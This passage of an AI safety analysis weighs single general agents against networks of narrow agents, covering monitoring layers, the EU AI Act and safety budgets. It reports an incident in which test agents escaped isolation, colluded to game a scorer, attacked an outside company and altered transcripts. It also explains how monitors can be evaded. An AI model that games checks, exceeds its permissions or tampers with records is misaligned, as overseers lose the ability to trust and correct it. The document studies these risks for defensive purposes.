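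For household and factory robots, r should probably be well above 0.5. AGI, as defined here, requires only intellectual work, so about 0.4 seems more reasonable. With q still at 0.3, that gives 0.48 for "narrow first" and 0.41 for "narrow still". A reader who started at 30% should take a bundle more seriously, but the record is too weak to make either outcome a safe prediction.

### Observations that should change the estimate

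The table lists results that would justify changing r or q. The thresholds and the size of each change are judgements, but setting them in advance makes it harder to reinterpret the results later.

| Observation | Threshold by the end of 2030 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household robots | One robot reaches Epoch AI's production stage on three of the six household tasks, without new parts for each | Lower r by 0.05 |
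| Factory robots | In at least 100 plants, giving an arm an unrelated task costs less than a tenth of the arm's price | Lower r by 0.1 |
| Office agents | In audits of ten large companies, agents complete more than half of office tasks, with at least 95% needing no correction | Lower q by 0.1 |
| Company software | Large American companies still use more than 400 programs each, and staff do most of their work directly in them | Raise q by 0.1 |
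| Specialised models | Specialised models beat the newest general ones for two years in at least three of law, medicine, accounting, programming and biology | Raise q by 0.15 |
| Mixed teams of agents | On open-ended work with equal budgets, different specialists succeed at least 20 percentage points more often than copies of the best general model | Raise q by 0.15 |

Each comparison should use the newest models, count only work that customers need done, and apply the same unit rule as the historical cases.

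If only factory robots and office agents pass their thresholds, r falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and q from 0.3 to 0.2, so the forecasts fall to about 0.37 for "narrow first" and 0.31 for "narrow still". If only specialised models and mixed teams pass theirs instead, q rises to 0.6 and the forecasts rise to 0.66 and 0.59.

If a general machine misses its threshold in 2030, the estimate, q, should rise only a little, because most technology forecasts miss their dates. It should not rise at all if, for example, office agents are completing 45% of tasks by then and improving every year.

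## Where safety effort should go

The form AGI takes affects which safety work will be useful. Researchers who learn to make one powerful model trustworthy may still struggle to make a market of thousands of cheap agents safe. An inspector who can certify a program that reads medical scans may have no way to certify an agent that attempts whatever its user asks.

### Three kinds of safety work

Model work is the effort to make one general model safe wherever people use it, through training, evaluation and interpretability. In training, people or another AI system compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Evaluators test the trained model before release, for example by trying to trick it into helping with a cyberattack. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for the causes of its behaviour, which is difficult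 partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Safety work on groups of agents deals with what happens between them. An operator can give every agent an identity tied to a legal owner, record its actions, and limit which other agents it can contact. Lawmakers can decide who pays when several agents cause damage together. If one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent agree on an absurd price, the records should show what went wrong, and liability rules should determine who bears the loss.

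Product work makes each product safe for a particular use. An inspector certifies the product against a standard, as Britain's Air Registration Board did for automatic landing, and sector rules restrict who can use it and how. An inspector can test a tumour-detection program by running it on scans with known diagnoses and counting its mistakes.

| Form of arrival | Model work | Group work | Product work |
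| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One general agent | Helps most, because one system does nearly everything | Has little to manage until the agent deals with other agents | Cannot test every task the agent might attempt |
| Separate narrow tools | Has to cover many different systems, most of limited ability | Helps where tools pass work to each other | Helps most, because each tool has a known job |
| Network of different agents | Makes the members more reliable but can miss harm from their combination | Helps most | Can approve every agent and still miss what they do together |
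| Team of copies | Helps a great deal, since one improvement reaches every copy | Also helps a great deal, since copies can share mistakes and plans | Has the same trouble as with one general agent |

Safety work on general models would still have some value if customers bought only narrow products, because many of those products might contain the same model. A flaw in that model could affect a contract-review program and a hospital's scheduling program at the same time. Safety work on individual products would also have some value if AGI were one general agent. A hospital could still forbid the agent to prescribe drugs, even though nobody could test everything else it might do.

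### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler argued that a collection of bounded services would be easier to oversee than one general agent. Developers could test each component separately and in several settings. A component that only predicts whether people would approve of a plan has no wider goal to protect, so it should be less likely to deceive its testers.

Developers could also control a component without understanding its internal workings, by limiting its size, the information it receives, the examples it learns from and how long it remembers anything. For example, a translation service that returns to the same saved state after every document can't carry a plan from one document to the next. Drexler expected the pressure for efficiency to help too, since optimised components would have no spare time to think about taking over the world.

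Rival services from different developers could check each other's work. For example, one could design a bridge and another could look for faults in it. This works only if the two are reasonably independent. Drexler noted an argument that several superintelligent agents might converge on the same knowledge and goals, making them useless as checks on each other. Teams made up of copies of one model may already have a milder form of this problem, because the same model can both produce the work and review it.

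According to Overcoming Bias, Drexler's critics agreed with him that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than the insides of the services. But one critic it quotes said that services get harder to make safe as they get more powerful, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Drexler himself wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He warned that connected services might start to act like an agent without being designed to, and he wanted researchers to study the conditions that could cause this.

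### How safe parts can form an unsafe whole

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone on every input. The proof constructs pairs of agents for which this is true. It counts a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever asks to run a program from a list of dangerous ones.

A simpler example involves two agents and a locked door. One never opens doors but gives its key to any agent that asks. The other opens the door only if an agent has handed it a key. Neither would open the door when tested alone, so each passes its test, but together they open it.

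An inspector could test the whole group as if it were one large agent, but the testing could take too long. In one of the paper's results, if an inspector may have to watch one agent for up to N steps to be sure it is safe, a group of n agents may take up to Nⁿ steps. If N were 1,000, ten agents could take up to 10³⁰ steps, which is far too many for any computer.

The proof shows only that such groups can exist. Several experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice:

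- *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which agents took their turns caused large swings in the results, even when every agent had instructions to follow the same ethical standards.
- *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connected agents through trained links that carry numerical signals instead of text. Training the links on harmless tasks could change how the system responded to harmful requests, although the agents themselves stayed the same.
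- *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a comparison between single agents and organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations were better at meeting business goals but did worse on ethical criteria.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that the experiments it discusses don't establish that every agent was fully safe to begin with. Some of the harm might therefore have come from flaws in the models that only became visible in a group. If so, improving the models would help more than the proof suggests.

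Agents can also get in each other's way even when none of them does anything forbidden. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems and worsen the result for the group. For example, programmers' agents may compete for the same computers or try to change the same code. A lead agent can help, but a group that forms by itself may not have one.

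*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a group can pass a point beyond which correcting individual agents no longer restores order. Nobody has shown where that point is. The experiment with trained links gives some reason for optimism, because retraining only the links also reduced harmful answers. Safety work on the group can therefore sometimes repair a system without changing any of its models.

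### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues, who hypothesized patchwork AGI, also designed safeguards for it. Their plan has four layers: market design, baseline agent safety, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They expect each layer to fail sometimes and hope the layers will rarely fail together.

If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the failures are independent, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if in one event in 100 the agents alter the records that every layer relies on, the four layers together miss about one event in 100, however good each is alone. Smiths' three-channel landing system had a similar weakness.

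**Market design** places the agents in a controlled economy, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Information and money enter and leave through a few monitored connections. Each agent has a permanent identity, a registered role and a reputation. Before taking a high-stakes job, it might have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

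Fees would discourage agents from harming others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, because this makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Circuit breakers would automatically slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast.

The evidence for this layer comes mostly from human markets. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, and economists have long studied taxes on pollution and on rapid trading. Researchers have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. This finding is good evidence that a market of agents would need to detect collusion, but it doesn't show that the proposed detectors would work.

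**Baseline agent safety** sets minimum requirements for entering the market. An agent must resist hostile inputs, follow its developer's safety training, run inside its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping an agent can be hard if it has given parts of its job to other agents, because somebody has to find and stop those too.

This layer has the most practical evidence behind it, because developers already do much of the work. A system called CaMeL, for example, controls where data can go, so an attacker who tricks the model still can't make it send private data anywhere the system forbids. But developers designed most current safety training for conversations with people. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to need changes for agents that deal mainly with other agents, some of them hostile.

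**Monitoring and oversight** are meant to catch what the rules and entry requirements miss. Software would look for agents that accumulate unusual amounts of computing power, groups that suddenly get better at solving problems, and clusters that exchange a lot of information. Independent human overseers could investigate and intervene. Agents might learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so some triggers would have to be secret, as in a financial audit.

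The methods for finding clusters come from research on human social networks and need adapting because an agent can copy itself, delete itself or act through another agent. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) suggests looking for changes in the meaning of messages exchanged between a few agents, coalitions or polarisation in networks, and single failures that set off many others across a whole population.

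Regulation provides authority from outside the market. It includes liability, safety standards, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can acquire. The best precedent is company law, under which a court can hold a firm responsible without deciding which employee was most to blame. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. However, powerful people, or the agents themselves, might gain control of central registries and use them for their own purposes.

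Nobody has tested the four layers as a complete system. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures still need development.

### Will anyone use an insulated market?

The main objection to this plan is that companies may not want their agents in an insulated market. An agent is valuable because it can book a real flight or change a real program, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that each connection to the outside world is also a possible route for harm, which they call the leakage problem. People have already connected agents such as Muse to their email and bank accounts, so an insulated market would have to attract users who already have products that can do more.

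Competition can also discourage worthwhile safety checks. Suppose a check adds $2 to the cost of a job and eliminates a one-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 in damage to somebody else. The check prevents $5 in damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if the agent's owner doesn't have to pay for the damage, an agent that skips the check is $2 cheaper and may take the safer agent's customers.

Liability would reverse this. An owner who skipped the check would save $2 but pay an extra $5 on average, directly or through insurance. Safety certificates might also let careful agents charge more. But both solutions require a reasonable estimate of the risk, which Tomašev and colleagues admit is not always possible for complicated tasks.

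They recommend starting with narrow, well-controlled uses and allowing some monitored connections to the outside. Full insulation seems most plausible for testing and unusually dangerous work. Agent identities, activity records and liability rules are more likely to spread through the ordinary economy, because a bank or insurer could require them without moving every agent into a new market.

### The July 2026 message board

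In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate.

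The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together to find ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

Model safety and group safety both failed. Better-trained agents would have refused to take part, and better isolation would have kept them from finding each other. The agents also reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so evaluating the agents one at a time might have missed an important part of what they could do.

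A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of safety interact. Suppose a company runs a test with 20,000 agents, and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board. The chance that at least one will do so is about 86%. If better training makes each agent ten times less likely to start one, the chance falls to about 18%. That is a large improvement, but an 18% chance per test is still too high if the company runs these tests every week.

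The incident also shows two weaknesses in the four layers. Human review would have been slow, since a person spending one minute on each message or file would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale, and any monitoring system that relied on those transcripts would have missed what the agents changed.

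METR's account is limited because its data missed a small part of the activity and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The test was also unusual because the agents' task was to break into software. Agents working as office assistants might behave differently, but the incident is strong evidence that separate agents can become a group without anyone deciding that they should.

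### Models and uses in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and high-risk uses separately, so it covers both model work and product work. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models depend on what the models can do, while the high-risk rules depend on what the AI is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and assisting in surgery.

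| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What brings in the rules | The model's abilities | The job the system is meant to do |
| When the duties start | August 2025 | December 2027 for most listed uses, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Enforcement | The Commission, with the power to fine since August 2026 | Mainly national authorities |
| Official standards | None requested yet, though there is a code of practice | One published in October 2026, the rest still in development |

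The European Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

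The first serious test of these powers concerns agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders, which objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' self-reporting and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify it.

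The high-risk rules are behind schedule. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Companies need these standards because a company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the law sets fixed new dates, replacing a proposal to tie the start of the rules to the standards' readiness. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

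For now, the EU is enforcing safety rules for models well before most of those for high-risk products. That order would suit a world in which one general model does most automated work, but it came about largely because the standards were late, not because of a forecast about AGI.

Groups of agents fit awkwardly into both sets of rules. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office alone oversees a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. A network of agents from five companies could therefore answer to several authorities, each seeing only part of it. A general agent is also hard to classify by its job, since the same agent might plan a holiday and sort job applications.

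### Dividing a budget

To see how the forecast affects funding, let p be the "narrow still" forecast from the previous section, the chance that narrow systems do most of the work. Suppose a fixed amount of model work is worth 10 points if general systems do most of the work and 3 if narrow ones do. The same amount of group work is worth 4 and 9. The points are only illustrative, but they give these expected values:

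- Model work: 10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p
- Group work: 4(1 − p) + 9p = 4 + 5p

The two are equal at p = 0.5, where each is worth 6.5 points. The table compares them at several other values of p.

| p | Where the value comes from | Model work | Group work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.31 | Factory robots and office agents pass their 2030 thresholds | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.425 | About midway between the forecasts of 0.41 and 0.44 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
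| 0.525 | About the forecast if AI very probably belongs with the earlier cases (r = 0.8) | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.59 | Specialised models and mixed teams pass their 2030 thresholds | 5.9 | 7.0 |

A funder who put all the money into whichever kind of work had the higher value would choose model work at 0.425 and group work at 0.525. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, but choosing model work at 0.525 would lose only 0.3 of 6.6 points, or about 5%. It would therefore make little sense to spend a large part of the budget on a more exact forecast.

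The assumed payoffs may matter more than p. Group work gets only 4 points if general systems do most of the work, which seems reasonable for a single agent but too low for a team of copies. If group work is worth 7 points with a team of copies, and half of the general outcomes involve such teams, its average value across general outcomes rises to 5.5 and the break-even value of p falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. At p = 0.425, model work and group work are then almost equal, at 7.03 and 6.99 points.

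Funders usually pay for the best projects first, but the calculation so far also assumes that the hundredth research project is as useful as the first. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of the money spent, the best share for each kind of work is proportional to the square of its value. With the original payoffs, model work should then get 57% of the budget at p = 0.425 and 48% at p = 0.525. An even split would lose less than 0.3% of the maximum benefit in either case.

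Splitting the money also protects against a bad outcome. Under the simple payoffs used earlier, a funder who supports only model work gets 3 points if narrow systems end up doing most of the automated work. A funder who splits the money evenly gets 6 points in that case and 7 if general systems do most of it.

Some work would be useful in every form of arrival:

- reliable ways to stop an agent, along with any tasks it has given to others
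- records that agents cannot alter
- isolation that developers have tested against capable agents
- evaluations of models with their real tools and in groups, as well as alone
- independent investigations of serious incidents

If work like this is worth 7 points whatever happens, it beats both of the others for any p between about 0.43 and 0.6. At 0.425 it is almost level with model work. It can therefore be a good choice for someone who doesn't know which future to expect, even if it isn't the best choice in any particular future.

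Funders should decide separately whether to support product safety work, because manufacturers and their customers often have to pay for it anyway. A charity might add more by developing test methods that no single manufacturer would pay for. Large AI companies also have reasons to fund model safety work, so an outside funder should consider what an extra dollar would add rather than how important the whole field is.

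For example, a funder with $10 million might put $4 million into work that is useful in every form. That amount is a judgement, since the payoffs above are too rough to determine it. With p at 0.425, the square-root rule would split the other $6 million into about $3.4 million for model work and $2.6 million for group work. If p later rose to 0.525, the funder would need to move only about $550,000 from model work to group work.
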